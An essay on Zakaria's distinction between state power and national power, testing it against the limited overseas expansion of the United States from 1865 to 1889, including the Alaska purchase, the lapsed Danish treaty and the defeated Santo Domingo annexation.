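# State Power and National Power: Why Rich Countries Do Not Always Expand, and Whether the Distinction Applies to AI

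## The puzzle of a rich country that did not expand

In the study of international relations, national power is the sum of a country's material resources (its economy, population and industry), regardless of who controls them. State power is the part that the central government can obtain and use. Fareed Zakaria based his book *From Wealth to Power* (1998) on this distinction and tested it mostly on the United States. After the Civil War ended in 1865, the country grew into the world's largest industrial economy, but for about thirty years it did very little with that wealth abroad. It began to expand overseas in earnest in the 1890s.

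### How wide the gap was

Zakaria puts average American growth between 1873 and 1913 at 5 percent a year and British growth at 1.6 percent, in passages that David Gordon quotes in his hostile review, *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (The Mises Review, 1998). The American figure looks high. The economic historian Gallman, in *Economic Growth and Structural Change in the Long Nineteenth Century*, puts real output growth at 3.9 percent a year between 1869 and 1909. Over forty years, an economy would multiply by about seven at 5 percent a year, but by a little more than four and a half at 3.9 percent. Zakaria's numbers need checking, since a reviewer for the Foundation for Economic Education, in a review titled *From Wealth to Power* (1999), caught him confusing the national debt with the annual deficit.

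Still, the puzzle does not depend on the 5 percent. Gallman reproduces estimates that put British output at 97 percent of American output in 1870, 67 percent in 1890 and 41 percent in 1913. By 1890 the American economy was about as large as the British and German economies combined.

The American lead in manufacturing is harder to date. Zakaria says the United States had passed Britain by 1885. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* shows Britain's share of world manufacturing falling from 22.9 percent in 1880 to 18.5 percent in 1900, while the American share rose from 14.7 to 23.6 percent. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* uses a different series, in which Britain's share fell from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.0 percent in 1913 and the American share rose from 23.3 to 35.8 percent. Neither source has a figure for 1885.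 Drawing a straight line between the dates, a crude method, suggests that the United States passed Britain in about 1892 on the Macmillan figures and about 1882 on the Sourcebook figures.

If American industry passed British industry only in 1892, expansion followed almost at once, and much of the puzzle disappears. The comparison with other countries is still puzzling, though. Even on the Macmillan figures, American industrial output in 1880 was nearly twice that of France, which was then acquiring an empire.

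Princeton University Press's summary of *From Wealth to Power* (1999) calls the United States the richest country in the world by 1885, which can only mean richest in total. Income per head was still higher in Britain in 1870, and the United States had moved ahead by 1913, according to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*. But by total output, China was still slightly ahead of the United States in 1890.

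Yet around 1890 the American army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and the navy was weaker than Italy's, although the Italian economy was about a quarter the size of the American one. Benjamin Tracy, the Secretary of the Navy, reported to Congress in November 1889 that the United States would have 42 effective warships, including three battleships, once the yards had finished every ship Congress had authorized (excerpted in Classics of Strategy's *Benjamin F. Tracy, Annual Report of the Secretary of the Navy (1889)*). Britain had 367 built, under construction or planned, France had 260, and Austria-Hungary, eleventh on Tracy's list of foreign fleets, had 56. Earlier that year a hurricane at Apia, in Samoa, had wrecked or disabled three American warships, leaving the country with no effective naval force in the Pacific.

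Tracy was asking for twenty battleships, so he had every reason to make the fleet look feeble. But he also told Congress that customs duties at a single port brought in more in six months than the country could spend on a new navy in six years. The government was even paying its creditors a premium so that it could retire its debt early. The fleet was therefore not small in 1889 for lack of money. A government can have money without being able to put it to a chosen use.

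Between 1865 and 1890 the United States acquired Alaska, the tiny Midway Islands and basing rights in Samoa. In the same years Britain and France each took more than three million square miles of new colonies, according to a passage from Zakaria quoted in The Mises Review. Alaska covers more than half a million square miles, but it was a single purchase, made in 1867, and no similar acquisition followed for decades.

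### Why Europeans found this odd

European statesmen used the term "Dutch disease" to describe a rich country that had little international influence. Their model was the eighteenth-century Netherlands, which had great private prosperity and commercial skill but was no longer a great power. (Economists now use the term differently. As Middle East Forum's *Oil Booms and Business Busts* explains, when a country exports a lot of oil or gas, its currency rises and its other products become harder to sell abroad.) By Zakaria's account, the United States had the political form of the disease for about thirty years.

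The diagnosis rested on a belief that capabilities shape intentions. A government with more money can afford more soldiers, ships and envoys, and once it has them it finds uses for them. Several historians and political scientists reached much the same view in the 1980s after studying several centuries of evidence. The review article *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose, 1998) quotes Robert Gilpin's version, which is that a richer and more powerful state chooses a larger bundle of goals than a poorer one. Paul Kennedy found a clear connection "in the long run" between a great power's economic rise and its military rise.

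Gordon argues in The Mises Review that many European states expanded as they grew richer during one period, but that this does not establish a general law of how states behave. The framers of the American constitution wanted a limited government that would find foreign adventures difficult, and for a century they more or less got one. On this view, it was not abnormal for the United States to grow rich without expanding.

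The objection is fair against talk of laws, but it is weaker against the question of why a rich country did not expand. The United States became an expansionist power under the same constitution, so something else must have changed. Gordon is also closer to Zakaria than his tone suggests. Both think American institutions held presidents back, and they disagree mainly about whether to regret it.

Zakaria uses "expansion" to mean any widening of a state's political interests abroad, whether by annexation, a naval base, a protectorate, armed intervention or energetic diplomacy. Sabet explains in a review of *From Wealth to Power* that the term covers an activist foreign policy and participation in great-power diplomacy as well as the taking of colonies. The basing rights in Samoa therefore count as expansion, although they were obtained without annexation.

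Under a definition this broad, a dislike of colonies cannot by itself explain why the United States expanded so little. A country can dislike colonies and still keep a strong fleet, station capable diplomats in foreign capitals and take part in great-power bargaining, and the United States did little of that either. The broad definition also makes the number of cases depend a good deal on who is counting. According to FEE, Zakaria counts the start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s as a case of expansion, in the same list as the purchase of Alaska. But a navy is a means of pursuing interests abroad, and building one is not quite the same as having wider interests.

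### Because they can, or because they must

Most of the competing explanations of the American case belong to realism, a family of theories that explain what states do largely by their power and by the absence of any government above them. Realists call this absence "anarchy", a term that does not imply chaos.

Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* sets two kinds of realist against each other. It says classical realists hold that states expand "because they can", while defensive realists hold that they expand "because they must". Rose points out that the label "classical realist" covers writers who disagree about almost everything else, but here it means someone who expects a state's ambition to grow with its means. The United States of the 1870s clearly fits this view poorly, since its means were growing fast but its ambition, or at least its expansion, was not.

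Defensive realists can explain those decades more easily. They think that security is often plentiful and that sensible states can relax until somebody threatens them, so they expect a safe country to have a quiet foreign policy. They have more trouble with the 1890s, because they need a threat large enough to account for the change. Zakaria argues that, contrary to their theory, the United States usually narrowed its interests when it faced real threats and became more active as it grew safer.

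He also complains that "security" is too broad a word to test anything with, because nearly every government that expands says it is protecting itself. Tracy, for example, assured Congress that the navy existed for defense and not conquest, but in the same report he asked for a fleet that could threaten an enemy's coast, arguing that this was the best way to defend one's own. A historian can't tell from the words alone whether fear or ambition motivated Tracy.

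Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, also assume that states want security, but they think it is scarce, so even a state with purely defensive motives has to seek an advantage over its rivals. They give little weight to what happens inside a country because, in their view, outside pressure makes states in similar positions behave alike. If a state's position mattered that much, the United States should have behaved much more like Britain or France. The American case is therefore as hard for offensive realists to explain as it is for classical realists.

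Other scholars explain foreign policy by ideology, national character, party politics or the structure of the economy. These are called *Innenpolitik* explanations, after the German word for domestic politics. An advantage is that they take seriously what Americans said and wanted. But Rose notes that countries with similar domestic systems often act differently abroad, while very different countries in similar situations often act alike. Historians have also blamed hard economic times both for American passivity in the 1870s and 1880s and for American expansion in the 1890s, and Zakaria asks how central a cause can be if it explains opposite outcomes.

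### Rose's middle position

Reviewing Zakaria's book and several others in the journal *World Politics*, Rose grouped them into a school he called "neoclassical realism", which offers a way to resolve this puzzle. By his definition, the scope and ambition of a country's foreign policy depend primarily on its relative material power, meaning its resources compared with those of other countries, which makes the school realist. But power affects policy indirectly, through what Rose calls intervening variables inside each country, which makes it neoclassical. These variables are factors that stand between power and policy and change how much one affects the other.

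Rose compares the new school with three of its rivals. In the table, "systemic incentives" means the pressures and opportunities that come from a country's position among other countries.

| Theory | The international system | Differences between states | What produces foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Innenpolitik* theories | Unimportant | Large | Internal factors |
| Defensive realism | Important at times; the effects of anarchy vary | Large | Systemic incentives in some cases, internal factors in others |
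| Neoclassical realism | Important; anarchy is hard to read | Real | Systemic incentives, passing through internal factors |
| Offensive realism | Very important; security is scarce | Negligible | Systemic incentives |

The schools differ most in the last column. Rose reads defensive realists as using outside pressures to explain sensible behavior and domestic politics to explain reckless behavior, which he thinks is ad hoc. Neoclassical realists always start with a state's relative power and then use domestic factors to explain how the state uses it.

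When a country's resources grow or shrink relative to those of others, its leaders have to notice the change, and they often do so late or misjudge it. British officials around 1900 judged their country's decline by simple, familiar indicators that were not always the right ones. In 1939 Stalin expected France and Britain to tie Germany down in a long war, which they did not. Zakaria finds that American leaders changed their minds about their country's strength suddenly, after crises and wars, and seldom because of statistics.

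Besides noticing a shift in power, leaders need a government that can draw resources out of society and direct them. Thomas Christensen found this problem in the United States in 1947 and China in 1958. Truman and Mao each wanted costly long-term programs to respond to a shift in the balance of power, but neither could simply order the public to make the sacrifices. Christensen argues that each used hostility toward the other's country to win support at home. Power shapes policy only after leaders have met these conditions, and even then it limits their options more than it determines which one they choose.

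The chain can explain something only if "power" at its start means resources, not influence. It is circular to measure a country's power by how often it gets its way and then use that power to explain why it gets its way. Neoclassical realists chose the narrower meaning to avoid this problem. The same problem arises later in the chain if one judges a government's strength by how much it managed to do abroad.

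The American case shows that the theory is vague about timing. Rose allows that foreign policy may not follow power closely over the short to medium term, but he does not say how long that is. Thirty years seems long, though Sabet thinks it rather quick for a country recovering from a civil war. A theory that permits a delay of any length is compatible with almost any evidence, unless its defenders can identify what caused the delay and show that it changed when the policy did.

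Zakaria looks for the explanation in the American government itself. He distinguished national power from state power to ask which one determines how far a country expands abroad. The United States of the 1880s may have been a strong power behaving strangely, or it may have had a weak government that was doing about as much as it could.

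## What state power is and why it should matter

Zakaria takes the second view. He defines state power as "that portion of national power the government can extract for its purposes", and adds that it "reflects the ease with which central decisionmakers can achieve their ends", in a passage that Rose quotes. The definition covers two abilities. Extraction means getting money, people and materials out of society through taxes, borrowing or conscription. Direction means that leaders at the center can put those resources to the use they choose, without anyone blocking them. The American government of 1889 was short of direction more than of revenue. (Christensen's term "national political power" means much the same, as does the "extractive and mobilization capacity" that Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman discuss in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*.)

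Zakaria calls his theory state-centered realism. According to Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power*, his hypothesis is that leaders widen their country's interests abroad "when they perceive a relative increase in state power, not national power". *Analysis and criticism of Fareed Zakaria's state-centered realism theory* (Shojaie and Simbar, 2023) compares this with the hypothesis that Zakaria attributes to defensive realists, in which leaders try to expand when they see threats growing rather than state power.

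By Zakaria's own account, American presidents and secretaries of state tried repeatedly to gain influence abroad after the Civil War, while the state was still weak. Those years count against the hypothesis if it is about attempts to expand, but they fit it better if it is about what leaders achieve, or about attempts that leaders think have some chance. According to The Mises Review, William Seward, Secretary of State in the 1860s, saw an opening to acquire Cuba late in his term but let it go because he expected Congress to obstruct him.

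### Relative, perceived, and in the hands of the state

The increase has to be relative because influence is partly a contest. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Doran treats a state's relative power as its own capability divided by that of the whole system of states. If a state's capability grows from 10 to 12 while the system's total grows from 100 to 150, its share falls from 10 percent to 8. If Zakaria is right that state power is what counts, the system's total should also include only what governments can use. A huge economy whose government collects little revenue would then add little to the total.

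A relative increase in state power is also different from a high rank. In his Times Higher Education review of the book, *A theory of growing concerns* (1998), Alan Ryan notes Zakaria's admission that the reforms of the 1880s and 1890s left the American government far behind European governments. If expansion depended on rank, the United States should not have expanded. Zakaria must therefore mean that a government expands when its power grows relative to others', even if it starts far behind.

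Leaders must also perceive the increase in power. Zakaria's main example of a sudden change in perception is the Spanish-American War of 1898. The economy and the federal government had been getting stronger for years, but in his account the victory over Spain "crystallized" the sense of American strength. This helps explain why a gradual increase in power could lead to an abrupt change in policy.

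This evidence has two problems, though. First, Zakaria describes a sudden change in the perception of *national* power, but the hypothesis requires leaders to have perceived a rise in state power. A quick victory might well show both kinds of power at once, but a historian would have to find out which one the leaders had in mind. Second, the war was itself a large step in American expansion, so a perception it produced can explain what the United States did after 1898 but not the decision to fight.

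Perceptions of power can also change gradually. Aaron Friedberg found that British officials' assessments between 1895 and 1905, when their country was losing ground, changed through slow and scattered shifts in thinking, which crises occasionally sped up. William Wohlforth, who studied the Cold War, concluded that no single measure of capabilities would have let anyone predict how the two sides perceived their power. Rose concedes that critics may see perception as "a giant fudge factor" that scholars can bring in whenever policy and power fail to match. To avoid this, scholars can date the perception from what leaders wrote before they acted, rather than infer it from their actions.

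Finally, the increase has to be in state power. The word "state" is easy to drop. Shojaie and Simbar, for example, first write of a rise in the *country's* power and only later of a rise in state power. Without that word, the hypothesis becomes classical realism again, which the American experience of the 1870s contradicts.

### What makes a state strong

Zakaria breaks state strength into scope, autonomy, coherence and capacity. In Sabet's summary, he also describes a spectrum from states that are "cohesive, autonomous, wealthy, and maximal" to states that are divided, penetrated by society, poor and minimal. These traits correspond to the four components and give a fair idea of what each one means. Of the historical examples that follow, only the American ones are Zakaria's.

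Scope is the range of things a government takes on. Germany had wide scope in the 1880s, when it introduced compulsory health and accident insurance and Prussia was buying up its railways. The American federal government left schools, policing and poor relief to the states and towns, and had no agency to regulate railways until 1887. A government with wide scope already has officials and records all over the country, which makes it easier to tax and conscript, but it also has more to pay for at home.

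A state's autonomy is its ability to act against the wishes of powerful groups in society. The Japanese government of the 1870s had a great deal of autonomy. Most of its leaders came from the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, yet they conscripted commoners into the army, converted the samurai's stipends into bonds worth much less, and crushed the revolt that followed. The government of Poland-Lithuania lacked such autonomy in the eighteenth century. The nobles elected the king, a single deputy could break up a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed, and in 1717 parliament capped the army at 24,000 men. By 1795 its neighbors had divided up the whole country.

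Coherence means that the parts of the government work together. In Britain the cabinet normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so the people who decide on a policy can also get the money for it. In the Dutch Republic, by contrast, all seven provinces in principle had to agree to a war or a new tax.

Capacity is the ability to raise money and run things competently. Eighteenth-century Britain had salaried excise officers who collected taxes on beer, salt and soap, and lenders trusted the government enough to finance its wars. In the late nineteenth century, China's government collected only a few percent of the country's output, and in 1895 it lost a war to Japan, whose economy was far smaller.

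The four components of state power don't always occur together, so some states are hard to place on a single scale from weak to strong. The Dutch Republic of the seventeenth century, for example, had capacity without much coherence. Its government taxed people more heavily than almost any other in Europe and borrowed at lower interest rates. After the republic's long wars against France, interest on the debt took up more than half the revenue of Holland, the richest province. The government still collected that money but could not spend it on anything else.

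Sabet also cites the Vietnam War as an example. He thinks the Vietnamese state could organize its society and draw resources from it in a way that the United States, with far greater assets, could not. That may be so, but American leaders also chose to commit only part of their country's strength, so the example does not separate what a state can't do from what its leaders decide not to do.

### The argument, premise by premise

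Zakaria's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments, not nations, make foreign policy.
2. Governments can use only the resources that they can extract and direct.
3. Leaders want more influence abroad when they can get it.
4. So expansion follows state power, and follows national power only as far as national power becomes state power.

Zakaria's first premise is "Statesmen, not nations, confront the international system". This is close to true by definition, since "foreign policy" ordinarily means what governments do, and Zakaria counts as expansion only a widening of a *state's* political interests. But it still includes a historical assumption, that governments lead expansion. The East India Company, a private business with its own army, conquered much of India before the British government took over direct rule in 1858. British politicians supervised the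 company and sometimes rescued it, but it paid its soldiers largely from Indian taxes, so the British state did not have to extract most of the resources from British society. State power at home predicts expansion less well when merchants and settlers expand first and the government follows.

The second premise is also partly a matter of definition, because a government can't spend what it can't obtain. The empirical questions are how far a country's resources exceed what its government can use, and whether that gap changes enough to explain changes in policy. A government's ability to extract resources seems to vary with the purpose. During the Civil War the federal government raised huge armies and borrowed on a scale Americans had never seen. Sabet argues that the war proved the resources were there to extract "if and when needed". Yet a few years later the same government could not get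 money for much smaller projects overseas. People who will pay to save the Union may refuse to pay for a Caribbean island, so a figure for state power that leaves out the purpose will be wrong for one of the two.

The third premise is plainly empirical, and the argument fails without it. Zakaria writes that states are "not resource-maximizers but influence-maximizers". Earlier realists left it unclear whether states expand to gain resources or because they already have them. Zakaria thinks they expand because they have them, and that their ambitions grow with their resources. Rose describes the whole neoclassical school as assuming that states, however they define their interests, are likely to want more rather than less influence over their surroundings, and to seek it as far as they are able.

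Ryan finds this kind of realism "excessively coy" about politicians' motives, about how a state converts wealth into military and diplomatic strength, and about whether the public supports foreign adventures. The idea of state power directly addresses the conversion of wealth into strength. It addresses public support mainly where the public has a way to stop the government, and it does not address motives.

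Zakaria concludes that states seek influence as well as security, but the blog post *From Wealth to Power reconsidered* (2011) finds no explanation in his work of why they want influence. Mearsheimer would say that influence is the surest way to be safe. The historian William Appleman Williams and his followers thought American leaders wanted overseas markets. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought expansion was an old habit that no longer had a purpose. Racial ideology and domestic pressure groups are other possible explanations. Zakaria mentions ideology in passing and owes something to Williams's school, but he adopts none of these explanations.

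Zakaria does have a partial answer, which Shojaie and Simbar bring out. He suggests that a nation's sense of insecurity grows with its power, a national-security version of Parkinson's law, the joke that work expands to fill the time available. A stronger state has more interests in more places, so it has more to worry about. Melvyn Leffler's history of the early Cold War, which Rose discusses, supports this: American officials worried about the Soviet Union partly because the United States had become strong enough to care about distant and future dangers.

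If that is right, however, Zakaria's theory is harder to distinguish from the one he is attacking. Leaders of a rising state would feel more powerful and more threatened at the same time, and both theories would predict expansion. Only the order of events, with power growing before fear, could separate the two.

Randall Schweller, another neoclassical realist, rejects the assumption that all states want more influence. He sorts the powers of the 1930s by how dissatisfied they were with their position in the world. He calls Nazi Germany a "wolf", the Soviet Union a "fox" and the United States an "ostrich", a great power that was largely indifferent. Rose replies that dissatisfaction may itself come from changes in power, since a fast-growing state's share of territory and prestige often lags behind its power. This may explain why some states were dissatisfied, but it does not explain the indifference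 of the United States, which had been growing for generations and had a far stronger central government than in 1880. According to Ryan, Zakaria concedes that his theory is not much use for explaining American foreign policy in the 1930s.

Still, a theory can be useful even if it assumes ambition without explaining it. If American leaders wanted influence about as much in 1870 as in 1900, their ambition can't explain why the country expanded more in the later period, and a historian can leave it aside. The assumption is a problem only if ambition also changed. The argument that state power explains American expansion in the late nineteenth century therefore depends on showing that the earlier presidents wanted to expand and that something stopped them.

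Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that there be something the government has the means to acquire, and that leaders prefer spending abroad to spending at home. Otherwise, a state might grow much stronger and spend the whole gain on pensions and schools.

### A worked example

The difference between the two kinds of power is easier to see with numbers. Zakaria does not supply this formula, and the countries and figures are invented for illustration:

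Usable power = resources × share extracted × share leaders can direct

Country A has twice the resources of Country B, but its government extracts 5 percent of them, and its leaders control only a fifth of that. Country B's government extracts 15 percent, and its leaders control half of that.

| Case | Resources | Share extracted | Share leaders can direct | Usable power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
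| Country B | 50 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| A, after its wealth doubles | 200 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A, after its leaders gain control of 0.6 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3 |
| A, after both changes | 200 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 6 |

Country A is twice as rich as B but has about a quarter of B's usable power. Doubling A's wealth raises its usable power to 2, still well short of B's. If A's wealth stays the same but its leaders gain control of 60 percent of the revenue, its usable power rises to 3. A would need resources of 375 to catch up with B through growth alone.

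The two routes also take different amounts of time. At 3.9 percent a year, Gallman's estimate for American economic growth after 1869, an economy doubles in about eighteen years. A new law or a change in the balance between president and legislature can alter the share that leaders direct in a year or two. But neither share can rise above 1, while resources can keep growing. In the very long run, even a superbly governed poor country will need more resources to become more powerful. This is why realists who study whole centuries can measure wealth alone without going far wrong.

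The formula's single figure, such as 0.2 or 0.6, is misleading because a leader may have complete control over one instrument of power and none over another. A legislature either blocks an action or allows it. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president with the support of 65 percent of them gets no treaty. The same president, as commander in chief, can send existing warships to a foreign port without a vote.

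Such a fraction makes sense only as an average. If leaders propose ten projects of equal cost and the legislature approves two, the leaders have directed 0.2 of the resources they asked for, whether the two were lighthouses or naval bases. Vetoes also create thresholds. When a program needs two-thirds of the Senate, a rise in the president's support from 60 to 64 percent changes nothing, but a further rise to 67 percent may let the whole program through. Expansion could therefore begin abruptly after a gradual rise in support, without any sudden change in what leaders perceived.

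The three factors also affect one another. Sabet cites a passage in which Zakaria says that economic growth created the need for a professional bureaucracy. If so, a rise in resources eventually raises the share that the government can extract, and some of what looks like the effect of state power is a delayed effect of wealth. A ruler may also have to give taxpayers a say over spending to get more out of them, which raises extraction but reduces direction.

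### Hintze, Tilly and Mann

The idea that a government's strength is distinct from its country's wealth is older than Zakaria's book. The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that external military pressure does much to shape a country's institutions. Prussia had dangerous neighbors and few natural frontiers, so its rulers built a standing army and a bureaucracy to pay for it. England, surrounded by sea, could do without a large army at home and left more of its government to Parliament and local gentlemen. This reasoning suggests that the United States, with an ocean on either side, would have a weak central government.

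The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the connection as "war made the state and the state made war". A ruler who fights rivals needs soldiers and money, and sets up offices to get them. These offices outlast the war and make the next one easier to fight. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly compares the process to a protection racket, but he also stresses that popular resistance forced rulers to concede protection and accept limits on what they did. This is the trade-off between extraction and direction again. Michael Desch applies the first half of Tilly's phrase to the twentieth century. He argues that two world wars and the Cold War increased the scope and cohesion of states, and that a long period with few threats might reduce both.

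Zakaria says scholars have paid far more attention to the first half of the slogan than to the second. His own hypothesis, that a stronger state does more abroad, is roughly the second half. The American case fits the first half badly because, by his account, the federal government grew in the 1880s and 1890s in response to problems that industrialization had created at home, and foreign threats had little to do with it. He thinks this is also why the American state was a "patchwork", weaker than the French or German state.

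This helps his argument, because if a war had built the American state, it would be hard to say whether state power had produced expansion or the reverse. The same problem arises after 1898, when the war with Spain and its aftermath enlarged the presidency, so the early 1890s are better evidence for the hypothesis than the years after the war.

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two things people often mean by a strong state. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor could have a minister executed but had only loose control over the taxes his villages paid. A modern British government can't imprison its critics at will, but it takes income tax out of wages before most workers see them. Mann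 pointed out that no state before 1850 could tax income and wealth at the source.

In Mann's terms, Zakaria's concepts of capacity and scope are mostly about infrastructural power, while autonomy is closer to despotic power. Mann's distinction is a reason not to assume that a state gains strength simply by keeping its distance from society. Wang, a political scientist who studies state building, argues that the social networks linking elites to the state help determine how strong the state is. On this view, ties to society can strengthen a state as well as limit its power.

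Mann's scheme is mainly about the state's relations with society, so coherence has no obvious place in it. The American government of the 1870s was weak by both of his measures, but when its presidents tried to acquire territory abroad, it was often the Senate, another part of the same government, that stopped them.

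## How weak federal institutions delayed expansion, 1865–1889

The federal government gave up most of its military strength within a few years of the Civil War. The Union army shrank from about a million men in 1865 to about 37,000 by 1870 and about 27,000 by 1880, most of them posted in the West. The navy sold or laid up most of its nearly 700 ships, and in 1880 it had about 9,000 officers and sailors.

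The civilian government was small too. In 1871 it employed about 51,000 people, nearly 37,000 of them in the Post Office. Ten years later it employed about 100,000, more than half of them still in the Post Office. According to the State Department's *Departmental Organization—and Reorganization*, the department had 42 employees in 1860, 80 in 1880 and 76 in 1890. In 1890 it had 63 diplomats and a total budget of $1.8 million. The number of diplomatic missions fell from 36 in 1870 to 35 in 1880, according to *Diplomatic and Consular Posts*. Only the consular service, which helped American merchants and sailors in foreign ports, grew much, from 236 people in 1860 to 1,042 in 1890. The fees consuls charged covered a good part of the service's cost.

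Nobody collected full figures on state and local spending before 1902, so revenue is the best comparison. *American Government Finance in the Long Run* (Wallis 2000) gives revenue per person for each level of government. The last column below combines Wallis's figures to estimate federal revenue as a share of gross national product, the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year.

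| Year | Federal revenue per person | State | Local | Federal revenue as share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | $3.32 | $1.72 | $2.17 | 2.5% |
| 1870 | $9.82 | $2.34 | $5.48 | 4.7% |
| 1880 | $6.39 | $1.70 | $4.98 | 2.8% |
| 1890 | $5.74 | $1.84 | $5.96 | 2.7% |

The Foundation for Economic Education's review of *From Wealth to Power* summarizes Zakaria as saying that state and local governments took in much more revenue than the national government in these years. Wallis's figures don't support this. Although the federal government's share of the economy was tiny by modern standards, it collected more than the states and localities combined in 1870 and about as much in 1880, and it fell clearly behind only by 1890. Wallis warns that his local figures are speculative.

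The federal government spent its money on far fewer things, though. Wallis explains in *Government Finance and Employment* that defense and interest on the national debt took well over half of federal spending in most years, and more than three-quarters during and after wars. Towns, counties and states provided most of the other services Americans expected from government.

Katznelson (2002), in *Rewriting the Epic of America*, identifies three causes of federal weakness in Zakaria's account: a tiny national bureaucracy, a structure fragmented by federalism, and the power of Congress to deny the executive money. In the main attempts at expansion between 1865 and 1889, Congress did nearly all the blocking. No state government stopped a treaty, and a shortage of clerks was rarely a secretary of state's main problem.

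### Alaska and the Danish islands

William Seward, Secretary of State from 1861 to 1869, was an ambitious expansionist. In June 1867 he told a Boston audience that with thirty to fifty more years of life he would give them "the possession of the American continent and the control of the world", as Brown (2004) relates in *Time of transition*. At various times he wanted Canada, Greenland, Hawaii, Santo Domingo (now the Dominican Republic) and the Danish islands in the Caribbean.

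He needed two-thirds of the Senate to get any of them by treaty. The Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations normally examines a treaty first, and it can prevent a vote by holding on to the treaty. If the treaty costs money, the House of Representatives must also approve the spending. The committee, the full Senate or the House could therefore stop a purchase of territory, and the president could not overrule them.

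The Alaska purchase overcame all three obstacles. On the evening of March 29, 1867, the Russian minister, Eduard de Stoeckl, went to Seward's house and offered to sell the territory. The two men worked through the night and agreed on $7.2 million at four in the morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Alaska Purchase*. Seward thought Alaska would help the United States dominate the northern Pacific and might draw British Columbia into the Union. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke in favor of the treaty for three and a half hours. The Senate approved it on April 9 by a vote that the Library of Congress's *Seward's Folly* gives as 37 to 2.

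The House then withheld the money for more than a year. Some members thought the land worthless, and some objected to the price. USGenNet's *The Purchase of Alaska* explains that $7.2 million in gold came to more than $10 million in the paper currency of the time, which worried Republicans in an election year. According to EBSCO, other members believed Seward should have consulted the House before the Senate confirmed the treaty. Relations with President Andrew Johnson were also very poor. The House impeached him in February 1868, and he kept his office by a single vote at his trial that spring.

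By then Seward's one advantage was that the United States already held Alaska. American officials had raised the flag at Sitka in October 1867, and supporters of the purchase asked whether Congress really meant to haul it down. Stoeckl hired a former senator as a lobbyist and apparently passed money to people who could help. On July 14, 1868, the House voted 113 to 43 for the appropriation. The final act preserved the House's claim to a say by stating that a treaty of this kind could not take full effect without legislation by both houses.

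Seward's treaty with Denmark went worse. In October 1867 he agreed to pay $7.5 million for St. John and St. Thomas, which had a harbor that would have made a good naval base. The islanders voted for the transfer and the Danish parliament approved it. But within weeks of the signing, a hurricane and then an earthquake struck the islands. In November the House resolved that, given the country's finances, it was not obliged to pay for more territory. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Sumner's committee held it while Denmark extended the deadline, and it lapsed in the spring of 1870. The United States bought the islands, with St. Croix, in 1917.

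The Danish treaty lacked support from the president as well as Congress. Ulysses Grant, who took office in March 1869, regarded it as Seward's scheme and made no effort to save it. Congress might have blocked the treaty even if Grant had fought for it, but this case doesn't show Congress defeating a determined president.

### Santo Domingo

Grant's own treaty is a much better test. He was a victorious general serving his first term as president, and his party held well over two-thirds of the Senate. If any president of that period could get an annexation approved, Grant should have been able to.

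According to Grant's *Special Message* of April 1871, the Dominican president, Buenaventura Báez, first proposed annexation. Soon after Grant's inauguration, an agent of Báez brought the proposal and warned that the country would otherwise have to seek protection elsewhere. Grant did not answer him or a second visitor. He then sent a man to report on the island, liked what he heard, and negotiated a treaty, signed on November 29, 1869. The United States would annex the country and provide $1.5 million toward its debts.

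Grant cited the Monroe Doctrine, the U.S. policy of keeping European powers from taking new territory in the Americas. He also wanted a naval station and, as Canto explains in *An Overlooked Success*, a refuge for Black Southerners whom the Ku Klux Klan was terrorizing. Grant showed Sumner an early draft, and Sumner promised it his "friendly consideration". Grant, who was new to politics, took this for support.

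Senator Charles Sumner regarded the Dominican president, Buenaventura Báez, as a despot who was selling his country. He also objected to the American warships that protected Báez while the annexation treaty was pending, calling their use a usurpation of Congress's war powers. President Grant could send the ships without a vote because he commanded the navy, but he needed 38 votes in the Senate for the treaty.

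Grant couldn't count on his own cabinet either. According to Secretary of State Hamilton Fish's diary, Grant complained that the Secretary of the Interior opposed the treaty, the Attorney General sneered at it and the Secretary of the Treasury wouldn't open his mouth. On May 31, 1870, Grant sent the Senate an added article extending the treaty's deadline and urged senators to ratify. They split 28 to 28 on June 30, ten votes short of the required two-thirds, whereas a simple majority would have needed only one more vote.

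Twenty-seven other senators joined Sumner in voting against the annexation of Santo Domingo, and most of the opponents were Republicans. American Foreign Relations' *Congressional Power* therefore gives him too much credit for blocking it "almost single-handedly". Teaching American History's *Special Message Regarding the Annexation of Santo Domingo* describes a range of arguments, including race, so the vote reflects motives as well as procedure.

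Later events help separate Sumner's own influence from that of the institution. In December 1870 Grant asked Congress to take up annexation again. He suggested a joint resolution as an alternative to a treaty, since it would need only a majority in each house. Congress had annexed Texas that way in 1845. This time Congress agreed only to send a commission of inquiry. In March 1871 Republican senators voted 33 to 9 to remove Sumner from his chairmanship. The Spectator, which reported the vote from London, explained that the chairman settled foreign affairs with the Secretary of State and then defended the result in the Senate, which shared authority over foreign policy with the president. Simon Cameron, an ally of Grant's, replaced Sumner.

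Even with Sumner gone and a favorable report from the commission, Grant couldn't revive the plan. In April he left it to the people and their representatives, "against whose will I have no policy to enforce". In his Times Higher Education review, Alan Ryan identifies both a personal conflict between Sumner and Seward and an institutional one between Congress and the executive in Zakaria's history of these years. In the Dominican case, the institutional obstacle remained after the personal conflict had ended, or at least lost its platform.

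### Cuba, Hawaii and Samoa

The other cases fit the picture of an ambitious president and an obstructive Congress less neatly.

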